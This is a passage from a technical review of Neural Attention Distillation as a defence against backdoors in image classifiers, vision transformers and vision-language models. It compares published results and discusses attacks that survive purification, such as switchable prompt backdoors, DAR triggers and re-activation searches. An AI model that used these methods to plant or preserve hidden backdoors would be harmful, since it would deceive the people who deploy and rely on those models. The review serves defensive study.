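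The student starts as the backdoored network, which makes this worse. If fine-tuning barely changes that network, the teacher is almost identical to the student, so the attention distances start close to zero. If the student also already fits the clean subset, it has little to learn from either part of the loss, whatever the value of β.

If the teacher has changed more, its attention maps can change the student more, but they may not correct the features that the last layer uses. In these networks, those features are the averages of each channel over all positions, whereas an attention map combines all channels at each position. A student can therefore match its teacher's maps while a frog image with the trigger still produces channel averages like those of an airplane.

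However, this does not prove that NAD must fail at low poisoning rates. NAD students have often ended up cleaner than a fine-tuned network, and large early updates can disrupt a backdoor even when it remains in the teacher. Wu and colleagues' measurements provide more direct evidence. Their curves for NAD resemble those for plain fine-tuning down to a rate of 0.1%, which suggests that NAD's second stage does little to change the pattern.

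*TARE* (2026), a paper on measuring the drawbacks of backdoor defences, compares how well the two methods defend against BadNets. The table shows its results alongside earlier ones for the same attack on CIFAR-10, with ASR in per cent.

| Test | Network | Poisoning rate | Plain fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 20% | 4.56 | 3.62 |
| *TARE*, BackdoorBench code | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
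| Li and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 10% | 17.18 | 4.77 |
| *TARE*, own set-up | ResNet-18 | 5% | 37 | 48 |
| Min and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1% | 99.83 | not tested |

Plain fine-tuning tends to leave more of the backdoor as the poisoning rate falls, and against the same attack it ranges from almost perfect to useless. In the test at 5%, NAD left 11 points more than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from only one of eight networks in that set-up, compared with all eleven in the BackdoorBench code. But the rows also differ in network and training, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the trend comes from the poisoning rate. *TARE* does not compare the levels of its two set-ups for the same reason.

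### Data augmentation and training length

The baseline also varies with the random changes made to the clean images. In Li and colleagues' tests, Cutout alone left an average ASR of 59.80% and Mixup alone left 69.69%, compared with 37.36% for their standard fine-tuning, which combines crops, flips and a larger Cutout square.

Comparing the Cutout runs with standard fine-tuning attack by attack shows how much the details matter:

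| Attack | Cutout alone, 3×3 square: ASR (%) | Standard fine-tuning, 9×9 square: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 28.17 | 17.18 |
| Trojan | 50.22 | 71.76 |
| Blend | 15.30 | 36.60 |
| CL | 73.33 | 75.08 |
| SIG | 99.95 | 9.18 |
| Refool | 91.86 | 14.38 |

The standard recipe's ASR was 91 points lower for SIG and 77 points lower for Refool, but higher for Trojan and Blend. The SIG and Refool differences are larger than NAD's lead over fine-tuning on any of the six attacks in the main experiment. Li and colleagues do not say whether the Cutout runs also used crops and flips, so it is unclear which part of the recipe caused these differences. They also did not report results for fine-tuning without any augmentation, which would show what the altered images contribute.

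Augmentation may help partly because it makes the clean subset harder to classify. A network that classifies 99% of the original images correctly will make more mistakes when a square is missing from each one, which gives fine-tuning more to correct. This would fit Wu and colleagues' explanation, but nobody has tested it by measuring the loss on altered images at several poisoning rates.

Recent comparisons also differ in how much training and tuning each method receives. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) allows plain fine-tuning up to 100 epochs, while NAD gets 10 for the teacher and up to 20 for the student. *TimeGuard* (2026), which adapts both defences to time-series forecasting, trains NAD's teacher and student for 50 epochs each. It also tries four scalings of NAD's β but uses one fixed learning rate for plain fine-tuning. If NAD did better in such a test, the extra tuning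 could be the reason.

### Results where plain fine-tuning fails

NAD cannot improve much on a network that fine-tuning has already cleaned, as happened in most of Xia and colleagues' tests, so an average over many attacks can hide what distillation adds. NAD would be most useful against backdoors that survive fine-tuning. The table lists such cases from four papers, with ASR in per cent.

| Test | Attack | Plain fine-tuning | NAD |
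|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | BadNets, trigger in the centre | 90.77 | 5.83 |
| Li and colleagues | CL | 75.08 | 9.18 |
| Li and colleagues | Trojan | 71.76 | 19.63 |
| Pang and colleagues | BadNets on GTSRB | 99.99 | 9.22 |
| Pang and colleagues | Clean-label | 97.14 | 52.74 |
| Pang and colleagues | SIG on GTSRB | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| The FTT paper | Blend | 94.14 | 48.14 |
| The FTT paper | Low-frequency | 93.57 | 75.47 |
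| The FTT paper | ATTEQ-NN | 99.47 | 99.27 |
| Huo and Wolter | LC | 54.37 | 44.86 |

In Li and colleagues' tests, NAD removed most of the ASR that remained after fine-tuning. Other researchers found smaller gains in most cases, and the ASR after NAD was below 10% in only one of their seven cases. Still, NAD lowered the ASR by a further 18 to 91 points in four of the seven, so the second stage can remove a backdoor that fine-tuning alone does not.

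Different settings probably account for some of the gap between Li and colleagues' results and the other results. Li and colleagues adjusted β to each attack and used a very small network, while the other three groups were proposing rival defences and had less reason to find the best settings for NAD. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* proposed no rival defence. It used the toolkit's default settings for NAD and repeated each test with ten different clean subsets. Across 288 combinations of attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning rate, NAD performed about as well as plain fine-tuning overall, but its effect on accuracy varied more. Only two of the other fine-tuning methods in the study clearly improved on the plain version, and neither uses a teacher.

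The poisoning rate still limits what new comparisons can show. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, published in September 2026, tests NAD and plain fine-tuning on three datasets with 10% of the data poisoned. At that rate, plain fine-tuning removed all four backdoors in Min and colleagues' experiments. Tests at 1% or below, with equal training for both methods, would show more clearly whether distillation helps when plain fine-tuning fails.

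## Attacks and architectures that defeat attention distillation

Besides the poisoning rate, the type of trigger and the network's architecture can affect whether a backdoor survives. Tests that vary these two factors include both NAD's clearest failures and an unexpected success.

### Results by type of trigger

Gao and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks on three main datasets at fixed poisoning rates. They poisoned 5% of the training data for five attacks and 25% of the target class for the clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10, that 25% is 1,250 images, or 2.5% of the training set. The defender had 5% clean data and a ResNet-18. Each cell gives the ASR and then the ACC after NAD, in per cent.

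| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 4.6 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 97.1 | 5.1 / 65.1 |
| Blend | Pattern over the whole image | 3.4 / 85.8 | 62.4 / 93.3 | 0.3 / 64.8 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 6.7 / 71.3 | 47.1 / 96.5 | 1.3 / 63.8 |
| Input-Aware | A different pattern for each image | 4.2 / 82.8 | 0.1 / 97.1 | 0.6 / 63.8 |
| Refool | Reflection | 3.6 / 86.2 | 1.4 / 95.5 | 0.3 / 63.7 |
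| Clean-label | Pattern on images of the target class | 9.5 / 86.4 | 21.1 / 3.3 | 1.7 / 62.7 |
| Average | | 5.3 / 83.5 | 22.1 / 80.5 | 1.5 / 64.0 |
| Average without a defence | | 99.4 / 94.2 | 99.9 / 97.4 | 90.1 / 80.0 |

No trigger defeated NAD on all three datasets. Blend kept most of its effect on GTSRB but almost none on CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet subset. WaNet and Input-Aware both adapt the trigger to the image, but on GTSRB one ended at 47.1% and the other at 0.1%. Refool is as hard to see as Blend or WaNet, and NAD removed it on all three datasets. So neither the visibility of a trigger nor its dependence on the image predicts how well NAD works.

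These figures are favourable to NAD on ASR, because Gao and colleagues picked the best of eight values of β for each attack, but less favourable on accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, NAD lowered accuracy by between 14 and 18 points for every trigger. The drop was 17 points even for the clean-label attack, which had an ASR of only 42.8% before the defence. Such a uniform loss probably comes from the training settings or the small amount of clean data, since the backdoors were so different.

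With the same clean data, fine-pruning kept more accuracy on CIFAR-10 (91.5% on average) but left an average ASR of 75.8%. It removed the BadNets backdoor but mostly failed against the other attacks. On GTSRB, it did better than NAD against WaNet, with an ASR of 21.4%.

The backdoors that survived NAD could be separated from the network's ordinary task. Gao and colleagues' own defence trains a new network on the poisoned data, using ten clean images per class to help sort clean images from poisoned ones. Its ASR was at most 1.7% in all 18 cases, and its average accuracy was higher than NAD's on every dataset. A defender who has only the finished network cannot do this, so NAD's failure on GTSRB may be due as much to the defender's lack of information as to the trigger.

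### Is Blend especially hard to remove?

Wu and colleagues single out Blend as a strong attack because it scored badly for the defender on all four of their datasets, whichever defence they used. Their score, the defence effectiveness rating, combines the fall in ASR with the fall in accuracy:

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1) / 2,

where ΔASR and ΔACC are the two falls, written as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that removes a perfect backdoor at no cost scores 1.

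Applying the formula to published results for NAD against Blend gives a mixed picture:

| Test | ASR before and after (%) | ACC before and after (%) | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 99.97 → 4.04 | 84.95 → 81.68 | 0.96 |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 98.3 → 3.4 | 94.1 → 85.8 | 0.93 |
| Gao and colleagues, ImageNet subset | 99.5 → 0.3 | 82.5 → 64.8 | 0.91 |
| Xia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.42 → 2.33 | 82.76 → 79.09 | 0.87 |
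| The FTT paper, CIFAR-10 | 99.76 → 48.14 | 93.54 → 92.18 | 0.75 |
| Gao and colleagues, GTSRB | 99.4 → 62.4 | 97.2 → 93.3 | 0.67 |

The scores depend partly on the backdoor's initial strength. Xia and colleagues' result scores lower than Gao and colleagues' result on the ImageNet subset, although NAD removed nearly all of the backdoor in both tests and reduced accuracy by 14 points less in Xia and colleagues' test. Xia and colleagues' backdoor was weaker at the start, so there was less for NAD to remove. Even so, the scores cover most of the range between a useless defence and a nearly perfect one, so Blend is hard for NAD to remove in some settings and easy in others. The FTT paper's score of 0.75 is among the poor ones, on the same architecture that Wu and colleagues' overview used, PreAct-ResNet18.

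Wu and colleagues suggest that Blend may be strong partly because its pattern is the same in every image. A fixed pattern is not enough to make an attack strong, though, because the BadNets checkerboard is also fixed and most defences in the benchmark remove it easily.

NAD compares attention maps only on clean images, so the shape that a trigger leaves in a map affects training indirectly at most. This weakens another possible explanation for any difficulty NAD has with Blend, which is that a pattern spread over the whole image can raise the response everywhere, and normalisation largely hides an even rise. A patch, by contrast, makes one corner of the map stand out. SIG's stripes also cover the whole image, and NAD removed that backdoor in Li and colleagues' tests but not in Pang and colleagues' tests on GTSRB.

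### Two harder tests by NAD's developers

NAD reduced the ASR to 5.83% when Li and colleagues moved the BadNets checkerboard to the centre of the image, and to 9.7% for their all-target attack. Both results are good for NAD, but neither test involves an attacker who designs the backdoor to survive it. The network learned the centred checkerboard through ordinary training. An attacker who knew the defence could run it on their own network and release the network only if the backdoor survived.

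The defender also had the advantage of moving second, because Li and colleagues adjusted β to the attack. In a demanding test, the defender would fix the whole procedure first, including the rule for choosing β, and the attacker would then adapt the attack to it.

The all-target attack is harder for the attacker as well. To produce the attacker's intended label, the network must identify the object's true class and then output the next one, so a stamped image whose object it misidentifies usually counts as a failed attack. This helps explain why the ASR was only 79% before any defence. After NAD, ordinary errors would account for about 2 of the remaining 9.7 percentage points in a network with 80% accuracy.

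GraphNAD withstood the closest thing to an adaptive test, but that test was on graph networks and used a different loss. Some image attacks survive NAD even though they weren't designed to defeat it, as ATTEQ-NN did in the FTT paper's tests, so an attacker may be able to use an existing attack instead of designing a new one.

### Backdoors that clean images support

Most triggers never occur in clean data, but the DAR attack in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* uses a pattern that a few per cent of ordinary photographs contain. The paper tests a local version, where the pattern occupies a small area, and a global version, where it consists of broad variations across the image.

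The main experiment used ordinary distillation on ImageNet. A new ResNet-18 learned from a backdoored ResNet-50, using clean images only:

| Attack | Teacher's ASR (%) | Student's ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11 | 0.11 |
| Blend | 99.89 | 0.10 |
| WaNet | 99.98 | 0.09 |
| Refool | 97.73 | 0.80 |
| DAR, local | 99.95 | 96.23 |
| DAR, global | 100 | 96.65 |

With a smaller teacher and student, the two DAR students had ASRs of 94.83% and 98.96%. The abstract's claim that the ASR stays above 96% is therefore slightly too strong, since one of the four students falls below that level.

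The attack sets its poisoning rate to match the share of clean images that contain the pattern, which was 5% for the local version and 3% for the global one. In a clean subset of 2,500 images, about 75 to 125 would contain the pattern, and none would contain the checkerboard. The teacher is biased towards the target label on the images with the pattern, and the student copies this bias.

The inner layers show a similar pattern. For each attack, the researchers found the four channels that contribute most to the target label when the trigger is present, then measured how much these channels contribute on clean images. The channels ranked between the 1st and 21st percentiles of all channels for the four ordinary attacks, and at the 28th and 79th in the two DAR teachers. NAD has trouble affecting neurons that are inactive on clean images. DAR's neurons are active on those images, but if a fine-tuned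 teacher uses the same channels in the same way, matching its attention maps does not train the student to change them.

The labels, by contrast, contradict the backdoor, because a clean image that happens to contain the pattern still has its true label. In ordinary distillation, the teacher and the labels therefore train the student toward different answers on such images, and their relative weights matter. Lowering the weight on the teacher's outputs from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced the ASR of the local version from 94.83% to 52.51%, but that of the global version only from 98.96% to 94.82%.

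According to the paper, the global version is hard to remove because its pattern is much more common in some classes than in others. The network can use the pattern to recognise those classes, so training on clean images favours keeping the features that the backdoor needs, since suppressing them would lower accuracy. Clean images can in principle still teach the network to stop linking those features to the target label, but they do not identify the features as part of a backdoor.

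The paper lists NAD, using 1% of the ImageNet training data, among the defences, but its results table has no figures for NAD. The student experiment is a poor substitute for those figures because it trains a new network to copy outputs.

The results for plain fine-tuning are more relevant, because that is how NAD makes its teacher:

| Version of DAR | Network | ASR after plain fine-tuning (%) | ACC before and after (%) |
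|---|---|---|---|
| Local | ResNet-50 | 35.2 | 73.12 → 71.4 |
| Local | ResNet-18 | 21.6 | 67.22 → 56.3 |
| Global | ResNet-50 | 99.8 | 74.62 → 69.1 |
| Global | ResNet-18 | 3.0 | 68.17 → 54.7 |

In three of the four cases, fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, though on ResNet-18 it also lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 points. This conflicts with a strong claim that clean images cannot remove such a link. For the global version on ResNet-50, however, NAD's teacher would have kept the entire backdoor, and the attention maps would then tend to preserve what training on the labels is meant to remove. The most useful test would be to run NAD directly on that network.

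Under DAR, the student's ASR was zero when the distillation images came from 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the target. With the target class included, it was 94.68% for the local version and 99.96% for the global one. This may be only because a student never learns to predict a class it has not seen. Defenders cannot exploit this in practice, since they do not know the target label and need the network to recognise every class.

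### Why the attention map suits convolutional networks

NAD's attention map needs channels arranged on a grid that corresponds to the image, as they are in convolutional layers. Convolutional filters are also small, so in early layers a trigger patch affects only nearby activations. Both properties are weaker in a transformer.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers. The common ViT-B/16 model divides a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of patches and gives each token 768 numbers. In every layer, each self-attention head produces a table of how much information each token takes from every other token. NAD's map instead shows how strongly a layer responds at each position.

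One could still build NAD's map for a vision transformer by summing the squares of the 768 numbers in each patch token, which gives a 14×14 grid. GraphNAD does something similar for the nodes of a graph. But the grid would leave out the class token, which has no position in the image and from which the model's prediction is usually computed. Self-attention can also carry a trigger's effect from one corner to any other token within a single layer, so the map may not be strongest at the trigger.

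These are reasons to expect attention distillation to work less well on transformers, but they do not prove that it fails there. A test counts against the method itself only if the defender can train the weights that carry the backdoor and compare layers that the backdoor affects. The two best-known negative results on transformers do not clearly meet either condition.

### A switchable backdoor in vision transformers

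Users often adapt a large vision transformer to a new task by freezing it and training only a few extra tokens, called prompts, that are fed in alongside the image. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai et al., 2024) considers a dishonest cloud provider that trains these prompts for a customer and keeps one additional token as a switch. When the switch token is present, the model assigns triggered images the target label; otherwise it classifies even triggered images correctly.

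They then gave the defender 1,000 clean images and applied NAD, with the large model still frozen. For comparison, they planted four ordinary backdoors in the prompts at a poisoning rate of 20%. The table gives the ASR (%) before and after NAD for photographs of objects (Caltech101), satellite images (EuroSAT) and scenes from a simulated 3D world (DMLab).

| Attack | Caltech101 | EuroSAT | DMLab |
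|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 50.93 → 10.09 | 98.96 → 64.59 | 99.51 → 32.43 |
| Blend | 54.77 → 8.00 | 95.89 → 71.10 | 99.48 → 25.37 |
| WaNet | 48.33 → 9.33 | 27.72 → 10.69 | 75.70 → 30.99 |
| SSBA | 89.99 → 1.23 | 99.67 → 15.76 | 99.56 → 24.29 |
| Switchable | 96.58 → 97.15 | 96.52 → 96.43 | 97.39 → 99.15 |

NAD had essentially no effect on the switchable backdoor. But Yang and colleagues explain that the provider can remove the switch during routine checks and put it back for an attack, and they say their defence experiments show that the backdoor is hard to remove in this clean mode, when the switch is absent. This suggests that the switch was absent while NAD ran. If so, the defender was purifying a model without the token that activates the backdoor, and no choice of attention map could have changed that token. I-BAU, an unrelated defence, also failed, leaving an ASR above 97% on all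 four datasets tested. The attack exploits the customer's lack of access to the whole model.

The four ordinary backdoors are better evidence about NAD on transformers. NAD lowered the ASR by 17 to 89 points in every case, but the ASR of BadNets and Blend stayed above 64% on EuroSAT. SSBA was the easiest of the four to remove on Caltech101 and DMLab.

Yang and colleagues also used a very limited version of NAD. They matched teacher and student at a single layer near the input, just after the prompts enter. The frozen model turns the image into the same patch tokens for both, so at that depth they can differ only through the prompts' immediate effect. The attention loss therefore doesn't measure the backdoor's influence on deeper layers. The initial learning rate was 0.01, a tenth of the rate in the original NAD experiments.

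Some of the improvement may not come from distillation. The provider trained each set of prompts on 800 images, fewer than the defender's 1,000. On Caltech101, the accuracy of the BadNets model rose from 46.11% to 81.44% during purification, so the prompts had evidently relearned much of the task. Yang and colleagues do not report results for plain fine-tuning, which might have worked as well.

### A vision-language model

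*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* tests NAD on LLaVA-1.6, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. The backdoor lets an attacker choose the description after training. In this test, the trigger was a small picture in the corner of the image, and the attack succeeded if the model described that picture and ignored the rest.

NAD reduced the attack success rate from 92.00% to 89.33%. These rates fit a test of 300 images, so about eight fewer attacks succeeded, a difference small enough to be chance. The model's score on GQA, a standard set of questions about images, fell from 60.45 to 57.17.

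The ASR could not have fallen to zero, because a clean model also often describes the inserted picture, with an ASR of 43.33% on the same kind of trigger. The backdoor added about 49 percentage points, and NAD removed fewer than 3 of them.

The likely reason is that NAD worked on the wrong part of the model. LLaVA has a vision encoder, which turns the image into features, and a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers applied NAD to the encoder, but they had kept its weights frozen while planting the backdoor and trained only the language side, so the encoder contained no planted behaviour to remove. Changing the encoder could still disturb the features that the language model relies on, which would explain the lower GQA score.

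The paper concludes that applying NAD directly to the vision encoder is of little use, and its figures support that. They are much weaker evidence about distillation in the part of the model that learned the backdoor. A fairer test would fine-tune the language side on clean images and descriptions to make a teacher, then match the backdoored model's responses to the teacher's token by token, with plain fine-tuning as a control.

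The failures on convolutional networks are harder to attribute to how NAD was applied. In their GTSRB tests, Gao and colleagues applied NAD to the backdoored network and compared its attention maps in the usual way, but the Blend backdoor survived at every β that kept the network accurate.

### Success in pose estimation

NAD can also work outside classification. In *Invisibility Cloak*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that locate a person's joints in an image, which a self-driving car might use to detect pedestrians. When the trigger was present, the networks placed the joints so that they no longer represented a person.

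The attacker poisoned 100 images, between 0.08% and 0.5% of the training data depending on the dataset. The trigger was a patch near the middle of the image, covering 0.4% of its area. Plain fine-tuning often fails on image classifiers at poisoning rates this low. In Li and colleagues' tests, a trigger in the centre was also the one that plain fine-tuning could not remove.

Zhang and colleagues tested four pose-estimation methods, including one that handles several people at once. The networks are largely convolutional, so NAD's attention map fits them with little adaptation. NAD greatly weakened the attacks but did not eliminate them, and the networks located joints in clean images almost as well as before. The researchers measured an attack's success by how accurately the network reproduced the attacker's chosen joint positions, so their figures are not comparable with a classifier's attack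 success rate (ASR).

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the attention distillation step, but they do not report how the fine-tuned teacher performed alone. Fine-pruning also weakened the attacks considerably while preserving performance on clean images. These backdoors may have been easier to remove than expected from the low poisoning rate.

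## What remains in a network whose attack success rate has fallen

A purified network can have a low ASR and still misclassify triggered images as something other than the target label. It may also respond to a slightly different trigger, or relearn the backdoor after a little more training.

### Whether the true label comes back

Robust accuracy (R-Acc) is the share of triggered images that a network assigns to their true class. Suppose a purified network receives 9,000 images with the checkerboard trigger and classifies 450 as airplanes, 7,000 correctly and 1,550 as something else. Its ASR is 5% and its robust accuracy is about 78%. No image counts towards both, so the two cannot add up to more than 100%.

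In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the sum was close to 100% for most combinations of attack and defence on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It was usually well below that on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They suggest that the true label is harder to recover when there are many classes, but ordinary classification errors probably explain much of the difference. Without any attack, one of their networks was 93.65% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 98.11% on GTSRB, but only 70.97% on CIFAR-100 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, so even perfect purification could not bring the sum near 100% on the last two. A fairer standard than 100% is the robust accuracy of a never-poisoned network on the same triggered images.

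A defence can stop a network from assigning the target label to triggered images without restoring their true labels. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports an attack on purified GTSRB networks using images with optimised versions of the trigger. Networks purified with SAU assigned fewer of these images to the target class than networks purified with two other defences, but all three recovered the true label about equally often. SAU had therefore replaced some misclassifications into the target class with other misclassifications. Li and colleagues measured only ASR and clean accuracy for NAD, so their results do not rule out the same effect there.

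### A direction in feature space

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that a defence can disable a trigger and leave the backdoor behind it intact. Just before its last layer, a ResNet-18 summarises each image as a list of 512 features. They average these features over clean images (μ_clean) and over the same images with the trigger (μ_trig), and call the difference between the averages the backdoor direction:

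d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖₂.

On this view, the backdoor has two parts. The earlier layers turn the checkerboard into a shift along d, and the last layer raises the score for "airplane" in response to that shift. If purification breaks only the first part, any other change to the image that produces the same shift will still lead to "airplane".

To check the second part, they moved the features of 100 images along d in a network with a BadNets backdoor, without changing the images. The average probability of the target label was about 7% at the start, 90% once the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger normally moves them, and nearly 100% after the full distance.

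They then searched for altered images that use this direction. For each image, the search adjusts the pixels in 200 small steps to increase

−CE(f(x), y_t) + λ · ⟨φ(x), d⟩,

where φ(x) is the list of features and λ is 1. The first term rewards the target label and the second rewards a shift along d. The table gives success rates in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Original trigger, after NAD | Optimised images, no defence | Optimised images, after NAD |
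|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92 | 99.78 | 63.38 |
| WaNet | 10.37 | 100.0 | 68.06 |
| Blend | 7.86 | 99.53 | 79.11 |
| Input-Aware | 10.43 | 92.36 | 85.02 |

After NAD, the networks still gave the target label to between 63% and 85% of the optimised images. By the usual measure, though, NAD had removed all four backdoors, because the original triggers succeeded about as often as on networks that had never been poisoned. The rate on those networks was roughly 10%, probably this high because the count includes real airplanes, which already belong to the target class.

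Abad and colleagues departed slightly from the standard NAD procedure by using a teacher trained on unpoisoned data, instead of a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network, and a distillation weight of only 0.5. The teacher therefore had no backdoor to pass on, but the low weight may have done little to make the student match it.

### Could the same search fool a clean network?

Even networks without a backdoor are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small, computed changes that cause a wrong answer. The search gives an attacker a lot of freedom because it optimises each image separately and, in the main experiments, could change every colour value by up to 32/255, or 12.5% of the full range. The paper gives 8/255 as its default limit elsewhere and does not state which limit applied after NAD.

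Abad and colleagues argue that their images use the backdoor because the images shift the features along d. This is weak evidence, since their measurements show that moving along d raises the target class's score far more than the other scores. Almost any change that makes the network output "airplane" is therefore likely to produce some shift along d. When they dropped the second term and searched only for the target label, they found similar success rates and a similar, though smaller, shift. They conclude that the backdoor can be reached in many ways, but d could also be largely the network's normal direction for airplanes. Comparing d with the average shift from other images to real airplanes would help distinguish these explanations.

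The experiment lacks a control that runs the same search on a never-poisoned network. Abad and colleagues tested such networks only with the original triggers. If the search also succeeded on 70% of images in a never-poisoned network, the results after NAD would not be evidence of a surviving backdoor. If it succeeded on 15%, most of the effect would come from the poisoning. The never-poisoned network should also go through NAD before the search, because further training can itself change how vulnerable a network is.

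Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran a similar attack on NAD and included a never-poisoned network, though they did not put that network through a defence. They kept the original trigger and added the same small change to every image, of at most 5% of the colour range. An attacker who can read the network's weights can compute this change directly, while one who can only submit images and see the output scores has to find it by trial and error.

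The table compares never-poisoned networks with purified ones, averaged over seven attacks and six defences. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Network and data | Weights known: never poisoned | Weights known: purified | Queries only: never poisoned | Queries only: purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
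| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |

The purified networks were more vulnerable than never-poisoned ones in every comparison, so the earlier poisoning seems to have a lasting effect. But on CIFAR-10, the attack achieves most of its success even on networks that were never poisoned. The difference is much larger on Tiny ImageNet, where never-poisoned networks are harder to push towards one particular class out of 200.

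For NAD on CIFAR-10, adjusting the triggers raised their average success rate from 29.04% to 97.16%. The first figure is high because NAD had failed to remove three of the seven backdoors. In the four cases where it had worked (BadNets, Input-Aware, Trojan and WaNet), the original triggers succeeded between 0.73% and 5.77% of the time. The adjusted triggers averaged 95.3% in those cases when the attacker knew the network's weights, and 64.7% when the attacker could only query it. On networks that had never been poisoned, the corresponding averages over all seven attacks were 85.0% and 57.0%, so the backdoor's remains may account for roughly 8 to 10 points.

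This casts doubt on how much of the 63% to 85% in Abad and colleagues' experiment comes from a backdoor. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, making the same 5% change to every image fooled a never-poisoned CIFAR-10 network 85% of the time. Fooling a network should be easier with a search that treats each image separately and can change it by 12.5%. But the two groups trained their networks differently, so only a direct control would settle the question.

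*BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoors that pass from teacher to student, argues that some published triggers are so strong that they fool networks that have no backdoor. NAD removed the backdoor in the paper's own tests, which used deliberately weak triggers.

### Traces of the trigger inside the network

Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure the remains without an adversarial search. They pick out the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network and compare their activations on triggered images across three networks. For each layer, they compute

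(S_purified − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean),

where S_purified is how similar the purified network's activations are to the backdoored network's, and S_clean is the same for a never-poisoned network. The average over all layers is the backdoor existence coefficient. If the similarities were 0.7 and 0.4 in every layer, the coefficient would be 0.5, halfway between a clean network and the original backdoored one.

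The coefficient often stayed high in networks whose attack success rate had fallen almost to zero, and the backdoor was usually easier to reactivate in networks with a higher coefficient. The coefficient was notably high for feature shift tuning, although that method is designed to change the features. Zhu and colleagues think the method mainly disrupts how the last layer responds to the features.

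A high coefficient does not prove that a network is still dangerous, because the network could keep neurons that detect a checkerboard without connecting them to "airplane", just as it has neurons that detect wheels or feathers. The risk is that a small change could reconnect the checkerboard neurons to "airplane".

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, designed a search meant to exploit only what remains of the backdoor. They first retrained a purified network on a few poisoned images until the backdoor returned. They then trained a small generator network to alter triggered images so that the original purified network gave the same outputs as the retrained one. The generator could change each colour value by at most 16/255.

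The first version of their search also fooled a never-poisoned network, so they added a penalty for altered images that fooled a network they had purified using the real trigger. With the penalty, the search raised the ASR of networks purified by five defences by 66 points on average, but had little effect on never-poisoned networks. This is better evidence of a surviving backdoor than either of the searches above, because ordinary vulnerability would have raised the ASR of both groups. The five defences did not include NAD.

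### Backdoors that return after further training

A user may later train a purified network further, for instance to adapt it to a new task. If the new data contains a few poisoned images, the network could relearn the backdoor much faster than a network that never had it.

Min and colleagues tested this by training networks for five epochs on 1,000 images, most of them clean. The number of poisoned images was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. On average, ASR rose by about 85 points in networks treated with feature shift tuning and about 82 points in those treated with the pruning method ANP, both strong defences. ASR stayed low in never-poisoned networks given the same training, so the new images alone were not enough to teach the backdoor.

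One kind of purification, fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels, did last. The average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.34% before retraining and 2.22% afterwards. The method is not always this effective, though, and in Li and colleagues' tests it removed less of the CL backdoor than NAD did.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the purified and backdoored weights in different proportions, which gives networks on a straight line between the two. Networks purified by the other defences tended to regain an ASR above 20% in the half of the line nearer the backdoored network. After purification with the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that plain fine-tuning often moves in a useful direction but stops too soon.

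Min and colleagues' defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM), is designed to create this distance. Before each update, it takes a step back from the current weights towards the backdoored ones. There it uses clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger to calculate a correction, which it then applies to the current weights. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which rose to only 4.55% after retraining.

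In tests on vision transformers, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that PAM resisted reactivation for BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware, but not reliably for Refool or SIG. Four other defences failed more generally. The paper's own method left an average attack success rate of 12.48% after reactivation.

Nobody seems to have published a test that retrains a NAD-purified network on poisoned images. NAD's loss has no term that pushes the student away from its backdoored starting weights, which suggests that the backdoor could return. But the large early updates may move the student further from those weights than most defences do. A test would also need to put a never-poisoned network through NAD and then retrain it on poisoned images.

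A never-poisoned control is especially important for large pretrained models, which can learn new behaviour from very few examples. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that after fine-pruning or another pruning defence, LLaVA-1.5 regained a high ASR from only 50 poisoned examples. The comparison includes an undefended backdoored model but no never-poisoned one, so some of the models may have learned a new backdoor rather than recovered the old one. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) includes a never-poisoned control in its tests on language models. After one of the defences it examined, ASR rose from 0% to 100% in one epoch of training on five poisoned examples.

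### What NAD costs a network without a backdoor

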